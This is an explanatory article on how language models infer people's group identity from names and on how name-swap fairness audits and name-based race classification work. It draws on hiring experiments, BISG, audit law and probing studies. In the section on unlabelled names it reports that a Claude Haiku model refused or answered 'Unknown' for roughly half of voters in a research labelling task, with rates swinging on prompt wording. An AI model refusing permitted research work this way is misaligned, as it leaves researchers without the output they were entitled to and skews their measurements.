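# How Language Models Infer Who People Are from a Name, and What This Means for Fairness Audits

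## Names as signals, and the test that swaps them

Prompts given to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often contain the name of a person, such as a job applicant, a patient or the user. A name is a cue, a detail from which a reader could guess a person's group, and a model may answer differently because of it. To find out whether it does, auditors write paired prompts, which differ in only one detail. A name audit uses paired prompts that differ only in the name to look for unfair treatment.

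*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) pairs the unfinished sentence "After receiving their degree, Lisa wants to become a" with the same sentence using Robert instead of Lisa. The researchers ran the sentence with lists of common female and male names on Apertus-8B-Base, a model trained only to continue text, and compared how strongly each list led to a given occupation. "Lawyer" was nearly even, at 48.7% for the female names and 51.3% for the male ones. "Doctor" leaned male, 40.7% to 59.3%, and the vague word "professional" leaned much further, 31.4% to 68.6%.

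### Three steps from a name to an answer

From the name "Lisa", a model can infer a group, such as that Lisa is probably a woman. It can then infer traits from the group, such as that a woman is less likely to want to be a doctor. Either guess can change what the model writes. Both are attribute inferences, which are guesses at a characteristic the model was not given, whether or not it states them. A learned link between a group and a trait becomes a stereotype when the model applies it to a person regardless of other information it has about that person.

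A name can change a model's answer through the group it signals, without any guess about traits. A model that writes "she" in a letter about Lisa uses only her likely gender, and few people would object. It is less clear whether a name should affect a model's answer about someone's occupation. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) gave four models biographies and asked for each person's occupation, changing only the first names. Over more than 12 million prompts, the models recognised occupations associated with one gender more often when the name was associated with the same gender.

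The three steps do not necessarily follow from one another, so a model with a strong association may not discriminate. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with Santiago's upper class. Given only a surname, eight recent models divided 100 probability points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. The same models then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with identical evidence under an elite or a common surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62.1 more high-status points than common ones, yet its scores for the applicants differed by only 0.01 of a point. Llama 4 Maverick had a gap of only 7 points in the association test, but it was the only model whose decisions showed a nominally significant tilt towards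 elite names, and the tilt was small. The correlation between association and decision was 0.20, which could easily be chance with only eight models.

When the prompt allowed the models to answer that a surname was not enough to go on, GPT-5.4 Mini declined to guess every time, although it had given elite surnames 40.8 extra points when forced to guess. A refusal to guess is therefore poor evidence that a model has no association with a name. The evidence for near-zero effects on decisions is also limited, because the applicants were synthetic and the prompt in the main test spelled out how to weigh their qualifications. Surnames might have more influence in a vaguer task.

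A model's answers can also change with a demographic cue even when the model doesn't guess the identity the cue signals. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that one model never guessed that a user was Black from their use of African American English, yet its answers shifted with dialect more than those of any other model tested.

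### What predicting text teaches about names

A language model learns what names suggest about people from text, not from a table of names and groups. In its main phase, training adjusts the model's weights over an enormous quantity of text so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Surnames, cities, pronouns, churches, sports and jobs are not spread evenly across first names, so a model predicts better if it has learned which of them tend to appear with which names. Some of these associations reflect how people live and some reflect what writers choose to say about them, but the training objective does not distinguish between the two.

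Researchers found this in much simpler systems years before ChatGPT. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, examined a widely used statistical model of word meaning that had learned from web text to place words close together when they occur in similar contexts. The model reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test, a timed word-sorting task. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) summarises their findings that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and that female names were associated with family words and male names with career words.

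Tracing an association in a modern model back to its source requires the training text, which most companies keep private, but the text used to train the OLMo models is public. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares how often men and women appear with each occupation in Dolma, the training text for OLMo 7B, and in the model's own output. The two were strongly correlated. Across all occupations, the model also mentioned women less than its training text did, exaggerating the imbalance in that text.

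Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model answers people. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3 through three stages of it. They asked for short narratives about a worker with a stated occupation and education but no stated gender, and recorded which gender the model supplied. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Post-training raised the share of women but did not erase the stereotypes about who does which job. The examples used in the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the shift. So an auditor cannot work out a finished model's behaviour from the statistics of its training text, and has to test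 the model itself.

### How much a name is evidence of

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, sets a yardstick for how far a name should move a careful reader. It combines how common the name is inside and outside a group with how common the group is:

P(group | name) = P(name | group) × P(group) ÷ [P(name | group) × P(group) + P(name | others) × P(others)]

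In an invented example, a group makes up 13% of a population. In the group, 60 of every 100,000 people have a certain name, compared with 2 of every 100,000 people outside it. A random sample of 100,000 people from the population would include, on average, 0.13 × 60 = 7.8 people with the name from the group and 0.87 × 2 = 1.74 from outside it. Seeing the name therefore raises the probability that a person belongs to the group from 13% to 7.8 / (7.8 + 1.74), or about 82%.

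Suppose that a trait, also invented, occurs in 50% of the group and 45% of others. Without the name, the reader should expect the trait at a rate of 0.13 × 50% + 0.87 × 45%, or 45.7%. With the name, the expected rate is 0.82 × 50% + 0.18 × 45%, or 49.1%. The name raises the probability of group membership by 69 points but the expected rate of the trait by only about 3.4. In general, the change in the expected rate equals the change in the group probability multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.69 × 5 points. Because that gap is small, even a name that identified the group with certainty would raise the expected rate only to 50%, and would still reveal little about whether the person has the trait.

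This holds because the two groups barely differ on the trait. Suppose instead that 90% of the group and 10% of others speak a particular language at home. The same name then raises the chance that the person speaks it from about 20% to about 75%, so it is reasonable for a model to offer to reply in that language. The calculation assumes that the name is evidence about the trait only through the group, which is a simplification, since names also hint at age and class.

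A model doesn't have to do this arithmetic. But if it treats an applicant as 82% likely to belong to a group, and then writes as though the applicant has the traits people associate with that group, it goes well beyond what the name supports.

### The correspondence experiment

Name audits copy a method that social scientists developed for testing people. In a correspondence experiment, researchers answer real advertisements with fictitious applications, put names on them at random, and count the replies. Employers see many things about real applicants that researchers don't, so it is hard to say why one got an interview and another did not. Assigning names at random removes that difficulty because, over enough applications, the two sets of names appear with equally good records.

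The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with four résumés each, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé got a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively African American one. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records, looking for the highest ratios of frequency in one group to frequency in the other. The ratio was 62.5 for Tyrone, 209 for Aisha and 284 for Tamika, compared with 30 in the invented case above. Because a name can only affect the results if readers recognize what it signals, they also asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the records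 but which many people did not read that way.

Half of the 4,870 résumés had White names and half had African American names. Those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American names. This difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the gain from eight more years of work experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate more for résumés with White names, from 8.5% to 10.8%, than for those with African American names, from 6.2% to 6.7%.

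Callback rates for individual names varied widely around these averages. Ebony got callbacks 9.6% of the time and Emily 7.9%, so a study that used only those two names would have reported the opposite result. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that chance alone could produce this much variation, because each female name had only about 200 résumés. They also checked whether employers were reacting to social class. If so, names more common among children of less educated mothers should have done worse within each racial group, but they did not. This is some evidence against a class effect, though with nine names in each group, the check could have missed a moderate one.

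Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. A Black name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. The proportional gap is much smaller than in the 2004 study, partly because these employers contacted about a quarter of all applicants. The two studies also cover different kinds of employers, so comparing them is a poor way to measure change over time. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries which found that hiring discrimination had changed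 little.

Kline and colleagues sent enough applications to compare companies as well as measure the average gap. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but companies varied considerably, with some favouring men and others women. An average of zero can therefore result from employers discriminating in opposite directions as well as from an absence of discrimination.

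### What a name audit estimates

An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so experimenters have to vary the rest of the application and rely on chance to balance it. A language model that starts each conversation afresh can read the identical file under both names. For each file *i*, write Y*ᵢ*(A) for the outcome when the file carries a name from group A, and Y*ᵢ*(B) for the outcome with a name from group B. The outcome might be a score, a salary or a yes counted as 1. A name audit estimates the average difference in outcome when only the name changes:

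effect = average over all files of [Y*ᵢ*(A) − Y*ᵢ*(B)]

Good audits also average over many names, for the reason Ebony and Emily illustrate. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), for instance, combines 200 names with 211 short biographies and 39 yes-or-no judgements about the person described. Showing the model one name at a time also helps. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models which of two names better suited a sentence, and the order of the names affected their choice more than the names' gender, age, popularity or race did.

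*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil et al., 2024) describes a simple test of whether the average difference between numerical answers is larger than chance would produce. The auditor takes the difference for every pair, then flips the signs of the differences at random and recomputes the average, repeating the flipping and averaging at least a thousand times. If the names made no difference, the real average should look like one of the averages from the random flips. Free-text answers can't be subtracted, so Jin and colleagues score how similar the two texts are and test whether the typical similarity falls below a limit set in advance. Auditors also have to allow for models changing their answers between identical runs.

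Swapping names isolates the effect of the name only if the rest of the text stays the same. Keita and colleagues compare two versions of one administrator's record, one for Mrs. Emily Walker and one for Mr. Ryan Allen. Work history, education and skills match word for word, but the first is a "people manager" and the second a "technical lead", and the pronouns differ. That comparison measures the response to all these cues together, so Keita and colleagues needed a further experiment to separate the effect of the header from that of the wording.

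Even when two résumés differ only in the name, a difference in outcome may not count as an effect of race, because the name only stands in for a group. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets two conditions. Race has to be a kind of summary of a person's many attributes and social relations, and swapping the name has to change the outcome just as changing that summary would. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) defines the effect as a difference in one decision-maker's responses, such as a prosecutor's responses to two case files. The files may differ only in race, which is the kind of contrast a name audit measures, or they may also differ in neighbourhood and prior record, as such files tend to in life. Both contrasts are causal, but they can give different results. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate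 when all else was equal, but a clear preference when the associated traits varied along with ethnicity.

A model can pass a name audit and still treat groups differently. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before it scores an application. A name audit would correctly find no effect, but the rest of the file could still reveal the applicant's race or gender. When they removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from real applications for teaching jobs, a simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

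## Asking a model to guess ethnicity or gender from a name

The most direct way to learn what a model infers from a name is to ask it. Dasanaike (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, using voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register. Each prompt gave a voter's full name and county and told the model to choose one category from a list. Six models labelled 10,000 voters from each state, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right for 83.8% of Florida voters and 83.5% of North Carolina voters. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached 78.5% and 80.5%. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, did worst, with 62.3% and 72.3%.

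The models differed most on Black and Asian voters. In Florida, every model correctly identified at least 90% of the Hispanic voters, but the share of Black voters they correctly identified ranged from 43.1% to 81.7%. Many Black and White Americans share surnames, so a model has to use the first name to tell them apart. Removing first names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in Florida from 78.5% to 69.9%, while removing the county lowered it only to 78.2%.

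North Carolina publishes its voter file online, so the models may have seen it in training. Gemini did about equally well on Florida's file, which the state releases only on request. This suggests that Gemini was not simply recalling the records.

### BISG, the standard method

Dasanaike compared the models with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the usual way to estimate race in the United States when records do not include it. BISG was right for 68.2% of the same Florida voters. The paper's abstract compares that figure with 84.7% for the best model, but the 84.7% comes from a smaller sample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG was right for 79.8%.

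BISG works in four steps:

1. Look up the surname in a Census table that gives the share of its bearers in each racial group.
2. Find, also from Census data, the share of each group's national population that lives in the person's area.
3. For each group, multiply the two shares.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%.

In symbols:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ sum of the same product over all races

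Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that a neighbourhood is home to 4 of every 100,000 White Americans but only 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans. For a resident with that surname, multiplying each group's share of the surname by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for Black and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for White. The probability that the resident is Black is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20%. If the two rates were swapped, it would be 80%.

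Researchers often give each person the most probable label. In the first neighbourhood, that label is White for everyone with the surname, including Black residents. Wealthy areas in the United States tend to be mostly White, so BISG makes this mistake more often for Black people who live in them. Dasanaike found that in North Carolina, BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest 5% of areas and over 65% in the richest 5%. The error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for each additional $10,000 of median household income in the area. Gemini showed no clear trend for Black voters, but the p-value was 0.06, so there may still be one. For Hispanic voters, both methods made more errors in richer areas.

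The comparison somewhat disadvantages BISG. Dasanaike's main test gave it only each voter's county. When Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, ran it on their own sample of North Carolina voters, its accuracy rose from 70.7% with counties to 74.1% with census tracts, which are much smaller. Samples with equal numbers from each group also lower the overall accuracy of a method that does best on White voters. When Pipal and colleagues reweighted their results to match the US population, BISG with tracts reached 81.3%, compared with 84.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the voters it labelled.

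### Nationality, caste, sect and gender

Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, tested a harder task, choosing among 99 nationalities. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right for 75.9% of about 7,500 names. Asking the model to check its first answer raised accuracy to 77.6%, while asking it to reason step by step lowered accuracy to 70.9%. The best of six classifiers trained on about 60,000 labelled names reached 48.1%.

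The language model was less accurate on rarer nationalities. Inoshita divided the 99 nationalities into thirds by how many names each had in the training data, and accuracy with the simple prompt fell from 79.4% in the most common third to 72.5% in the rarest. The real drop is probably larger, because Inoshita had already removed 74 nationalities with fewer than 500 names. In many of the errors, the model chose a larger nationality that shares the same names, such as Argentine instead of Uruguayan or American instead of Jamaican. It labeled Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, as Indian and Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, as French. Names like these are better evidence of ancestry or language than of citizenship.

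Of the language model's wrong answers, 43% were in the right region of the world, hardly more than the 41% for XLM-RoBERTa, one of the trained classifiers. Inoshita describes the language model's mistakes as near misses because 86.2% of its answers fell in the right region, but that figure includes the correct answers.

How accurately a model can guess someone's group depends on how much names differ between groups in that society. In Lebanon, where voter rolls record religious sect, Dasanaike found that Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names may overlap with those of other Christians. In land records from the Indian state of Bihar, where many surnames indicate a caste, it identified 97.3% of people from the Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities. In Rajasthan, where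 village heads' names lack consistent caste markers, it identified 48.0% of those from the Scheduled Castes. It also correctly assigned 129 of 130 Indian members of parliament to one of two categories, but these are public figures, so it may have used information about them beyond their names.

Chinese given names written in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, similarly limit how accurately gender can be guessed. Pipal and colleagues drew 10,000 of these names from a dataset of about 30 million shareholders, deliberately including many that both men and women use. Someone who always guessed the more common gender for each name would be right for only 79.7% of the people with these names. On the names closest to an even split, no tool was right more than 52% of the time. The tools did better on authors cited in political science journals, who are mostly Western. For at least 97%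 of the authors it labelled, each tool agreed with a research assistant who had read their public profiles.

### Names that get no label

All of these accuracy figures depend on how a study counts the names a model declines to label. Pipal and colleagues gave 19,998 North Carolina voters' names to three language models and seven older tools, and told the models that they could answer "Unknown". Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, seemed to be the most accurate race classifier. It was right for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only about half of the sample. It refused to answer for 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for 29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, labelled over 90% of the voters who reported one of the four main categories.

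Haiku left far more White and Black voters without a label than Hispanic and Asian ones, as these figures from Pipal and colleagues show:

| Self-reported group | No label | Right, among those labelled | Right, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 67.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% |
| Black | 75.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% |
| Hispanic | 18.2% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| Asian | 29.4% | 88.9% | 62.8% |

The names Haiku skipped were also harder to classify. Pyethnicity, a neural classifier trained on voter files, labels everyone. It was right for 90.0% of the voters Haiku labelled, about the same as Haiku, but for only 66.6% of those Haiku skipped. When Pipal and colleagues excluded the half of pyethnicity's predictions with the lowest confidence, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. So Haiku's high score comes mostly from which names it labelled, and a benchmark that ignores missing answers would rank it too high.

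The wording of the request changed how many names Haiku labelled. In a trial with 200 voters, Pipal and colleagues' basic instruction described the people as academic authors. Haiku labelled 50% of them, and 80% of those labels were right. With an instruction that presented the task as academic research and promised to use only aggregate results, Haiku labelled 82%, but only 61% of the labels were right. If its original labels stayed the same, it was right for only about three in ten of the additional names. When asked for the person's "ethnic or cultural background", it labelled just 1%. Gemini labelled at least 90% under every wording.

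Adding information to the prompt could also lead a model to label fewer people. In a sample of 2,000 voters, Haiku labelled 53.8% from their full names, but 31.1% when the prompt also gave their county. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt looks more like a question about an identifiable person, which safety training may discourage the model from answering, though their experiment cannot confirm this. As with the Chilean surnames, a missing label does not show that the model has no association with the name, and its internal activations may still separate the groups.

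Pipal and colleagues measured these refusal rates on particular models in March 2026 or, for Qwen, in August. Newer models may decline more or fewer names, so anyone who uses one as a classifier needs to count its missing answers.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Auditors need group labels when they study a system's decisions about real people. In a name audit, the auditor chooses the names, but a bank's or employer's records often do not include race, so the auditor may infer it from people's names. Errors in those inferences then carry over into the audit's result.

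Suppose that a hiring tool selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The groups are the same size, and the labels are right for 85% of each, with errors that have nothing to do with who is selected. The people labelled A are then 85% A and 15% B, and those labelled B are the reverse. The auditor would measure:

- for those labelled A: 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 40% = 48.5%
- for those labelled B: 0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 50% = 41.5%

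Because some people are labelled as members of the wrong group, a 10-point gap between the groups' rates appears to be 7 points, and the measured ratio of the rates rises from 0.80 to 0.86. Federal guidelines in the United States treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, so a tool whose true ratio is slightly below that threshold could appear to meet it.

In general, with two groups and errors unrelated to the outcome:

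measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1)

The measured gap shrinks more when one group is small. If B made up 13% of applicants, and the labels were still right for 85% of each group, the people labelled B would include more members of A than of B. Only 46% of the B labels would be right, compared with 97% of the A labels, and the 10-point gap would be measured as 4.3 points. An auditor who knows these two shares can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by their sum minus one (here, 0.46 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.43), but only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome.

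When labelling errors are related to selection, the measured gap can be too large. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with 500 selected from A and 400 from B, so the true gap is 10 points. Every A label is right, but 150 members of B are labelled A, as may happen to Black applicants from wealthy areas under BISG. If 120 of those 150 were selected, perhaps because they had better-paid previous jobs, the measured rates are 53.9% for A (620 of 1,150) and 32.9% for B (280 of 850). The measured gap is then 21 points, even though the labels are right for 85% of group B. If the 150 had been selected at the same 40% rate as the rest of B, the measured gap would have been 8.7 points.

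Pipal and colleagues found that labels guessed from voters' names can make gaps between racial groups look smaller or larger than they are. In their sample, 20.4% of White and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When they gave each voter the most likely label, every tool understated this gap, Haiku by 36% and Qwen by 65%. But Haiku overstated the age gap. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, while the voters Haiku labelled White were about 10 years older than those it labelled Black. Most of that error came from its "Unknown" answers for older Black voters. Pipal and colleagues think this may be because distinctive first names are more common among younger people, though they did not test this. Correcting for the number of missing labels in each racial group would not help, because the voters without labels differ in age from the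 other voters in their group. Using pyethnicity's labels for the voters Haiku left unlabelled nearly removed the error in the age gap but increased the error in the registration gap.

More accurate labels are therefore not always the best remedy. Counting each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities, understated the registration gap even more than most single labels did. A statistical method called BIRDiE did much better. It starts from BISG's probabilities, estimates how common the outcome is in each group, and then uses each person's outcome to revise the probabilities. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. With county-level BISG, it estimated the registration gap at 54.1 points, close to the true 52.9. The estimate was less accurate when Pipal and colleagues let the rates vary by county.

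BIRDiE assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome does not depend on the name. This assumption is plausible for party registration but risky for an audit of a hiring tool, because a tool whose output depends directly on names would violate it.

### New York City's rule, and whether to infer at all

New York City does not allow inferred race in the audits it requires. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, for rates of 44% and 52%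 and a ratio of 0.84.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says explicitly in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not impute applicants' demographic data or use software to infer it. Employers with too little data of their own can use records from other employers that use the same tool, or test data. For test data, the agency requires only that the published summary explain why the auditor used it and where it came from. This seems to allow the invented résumés used in name audits.

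The ban keeps mislabelling out of the audits, but it does not solve the problem of missing labels. Auditors leave out applicants of unknown race or sex and only have to report how many there were (250 in the city's example). If applicants who leave the question blank fare differently from the rest, the ratios will be wrong, and readers cannot tell from the count how wrong they are. It is also uncertain how closely employers follow the rules. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

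The case for inferring race from names is that many disparities would otherwise go unmeasured. Dasanaike points out that France prohibits collecting racial and ethnic data and that Turkey avoids it as politically sensitive. BISG cannot be used there because it needs a Census table of surnames, but a language model can use whatever categories the researcher lists. Mistakes about individuals can also partly cancel out in totals. From a sample of Indian voters' names, Gemini 3 Flash estimated the Hindu and Muslim shares of the population to within half a percentage point of the census. In Uganda, however, it put the Baganda, the largest ethnic group, at 24.7%, when the census figure is 16.5%.

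The main ethical objection is that labelling assigns people identities they did not choose and may reject. Pipal and colleagues raise this objection about their own work. Their sample included 2,000 voters who described themselves as American Indian, multiracial or of some "other" race, for whom none of the tools had a category. The surname-only version of BISG labelled most of them White. Pipal and colleagues also cite a survey of almost 20,000 scholars in which every gender tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. They argue that inferring identity needs a justification, and that the justification weakens when the inferred labels distort the estimates they were meant to provide.

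The objection is strongest when a label stays in someone's file and affects how others treat them. It is weaker when a study publishes only group rates and deletes the labels, although the people in the study still had no say in their category. It hardly applies to a name audit with invented applicants, where the auditor only needs to know what a name suggests to the model and can check that in advance. Self-reported identity is also not always the right measure for studying discrimination. An employer who assumes from a name that an applicant is Black may reject them regardless of how they identify. To study that, an auditor needs to know what the employer would guess, which may differ from both the applicant's own answer and a classifier's label.

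## What a network stores when it reads a name

A model's stated guess about a name, or its refusal to guess, is one source of evidence about what it infers. If the model is open, meaning anyone can download its weights, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while processing the name and check whether they differ between, say, women's names and men's.

### From letters to activations

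A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of a vocabulary that keeps "Emily" whole but splits "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The model starts processing with a learned list of numbers for each token. "Emily" has its own list, while the model must combine the lists for "Emi" and "lee", which also occur in other words, to process "Emilee".

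Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter file against the vocabularies of 12 models. Only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 64.8% of those typical of White men were single tokens in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12.1% of those typical of Black women. Popularity and length explain part of this gap, but after adjusting for both, the odds of having a single token were still 0.42 times as high for names typical of Black people as for names typical of White people.

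The tokens' numbers then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers. After each layer, it holds 3,072 numbers for each token, called the token's activations. Each layer has two parts, and the model adds the output of both to a running total. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "she" can include information from "Lisa" a few words before. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's activations separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

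*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) examines how an identity stated outright in the prompt affects a model's answer. The researchers used activation patching, which copies some of the activations from a run with one identity into a run with another, and measured how much the answer changed. Replacing the first feed-forward block's output at the identity word alone had nearly the same effect as replacing it for the whole prompt. Patching attention in layers 9 to 11 also had a large effect. The first layers seem to add associations to the identity word, and attention in the middle layers seems to carry them towards the answer. Names may be processed the same way, but the experiment did not test them.

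Tokens matter for name audits because names that look comparable to an auditor may be split into different numbers of tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching them on race, gender, frequency and length. They put the names into prompts about fellowships, jobs, medical assessments and loans, and measured the probability that three models gave certain adjectives at an intermediate layer. In the fellowship prompts, favourable adjectives such as "excellent" were 2.7 percentage points more probable with single-token names. At the models' output this gap had shrunk, and the gap for hiring had reversed. The cause may be that single-token names were more common in the training text, rather than the split itself. Either way, an audit that compares mostly single-token White names with mostly multi-token Black names could mistake an effect of tokenization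 or name frequency for an effect of race.

### How a probe finds a direction

The 3,072 activations of a token are like the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. If the points for women's names tend to lie to one side of the points for men's names, some direction in that space separates the two groups. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such a direction from labelled examples:

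P(woman's name) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w has one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The trained weights w are the direction. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and test it on prompts not used in training. With two equally common groups, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

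An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, a network might have two activations. The first is 1 for Lisa and −1 for Robert, and the second is years of experience. If the next layer calculates a score as 0 × the first + 3 × the second, the name has no effect on the score. If the first weight is 0.5 instead of 0, Lisa scores one point more than Robert with the same experience. A probe would predict gender perfectly from the first activation in both networks.

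To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. Besides patching, they can push activations along the direction (steering) or remove part of them (ablation). Nayeem and Rafiei steered the activations at paired names, moving one name towards a concept such as competence and the other away from it, and then reversed the edit. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, a later choice between two options shifted as expected for all 200 pairs. Later layers can therefore use this direction at the name, but ordinary names may never differ along it as much as the edited ones did.

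Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that Mistral-7B stores considerable information about social groups but barely uses it when predicting their survey answers. Robbani gave the model descriptions of 169 combinations of traits, such as Asian and Hindu, and compared the distances between their activations with the distances between the real groups' answers in American opinion surveys. In one small component of the model, groups with similar answers also had similar activations. Across all locations, the correlation reached about 0.63 for the best-represented types of group and was much weaker for combinations of race and religion. Yet replacing the whole stated identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of its prediction error. A probe on that one component came 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions did, though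 it was poor at predicting how the groups would rank on any single question.

Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only simple features of the input text. Activations cannot contain more information about a label than the text they come from, and the text may already reveal the label, as names nearly always do. Anyone with a list of common first names can guess gender from "Lisa", so a probe that does the same reveals little about what the model has computed.

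### A sign-off name against a style of writing

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared a name with a less obvious cue to gender, the phrasing of a request. Research has found that women on average use more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"), though many men write this way too. Van Koevering and Field took 427 requests (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with more of the features associated with women and once in a more direct style associated with men. In one pair, "Compose an email" became "Let's compose an email together".

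GPT-4 and three open models then answered both versions. Replies to the women-associated phrasing tended to have shorter words and be easier to read, mainly in emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies were also less formal in these two. They were no more polite, although the women-associated requests contained far more polite expressions.

In a further experiment, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a name to each request, using the ten most common women's names and the ten most common men's names in the 1990 US Census. These are the averages for GPT-4's job applications:

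| Phrasing and name | Words | Reading ease | School grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women-associated phrasing, woman's name | 281 | 34.2 | 13.4 |
| Women-associated phrasing, man's name | 287 | 34.4 | 13.2 |
| Men-associated phrasing, woman's name | 285 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Men-associated phrasing, man's name | 283 | 30.4 | 13.7 |

Changing the phrasing shifted reading ease by about 3.6 points and the grade level by a little under half a grade. Changing the name shifted them by about 0.2 points and less than a tenth of a grade, and had no statistically significant effect on any measure of complexity in any of the three kinds of document.

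This does not rule out an effect of names. With women-associated phrasing, GPT-4's emails averaged 193 words when the sign-off was a woman's name and 210 when it was a man's. That gap could be due to chance, or it could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Ruling out an effect of that size would require an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than a limit set in advance.

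It is also debatable whether the phrasing effect is a harm, since an email that is easier to read may well be better. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of replies and rated the writer of the reply to the men-associated phrasing as smarter in 28, the other writer as smarter in 13, and the two as tied in 64.

A model might mirror the style of a request without reference to gender. To test this, Van Koevering and Field first checked how well the complexity of a request predicted the complexity of the reply. For readability, request complexity explained 25% of the variation in job applications and 8% in emails. They then counted hedges and similar features that carried over into the replies. Replies to women-associated email requests contained 1.5 hedges on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Together, these features explained at most 34% of the variation in any measure.

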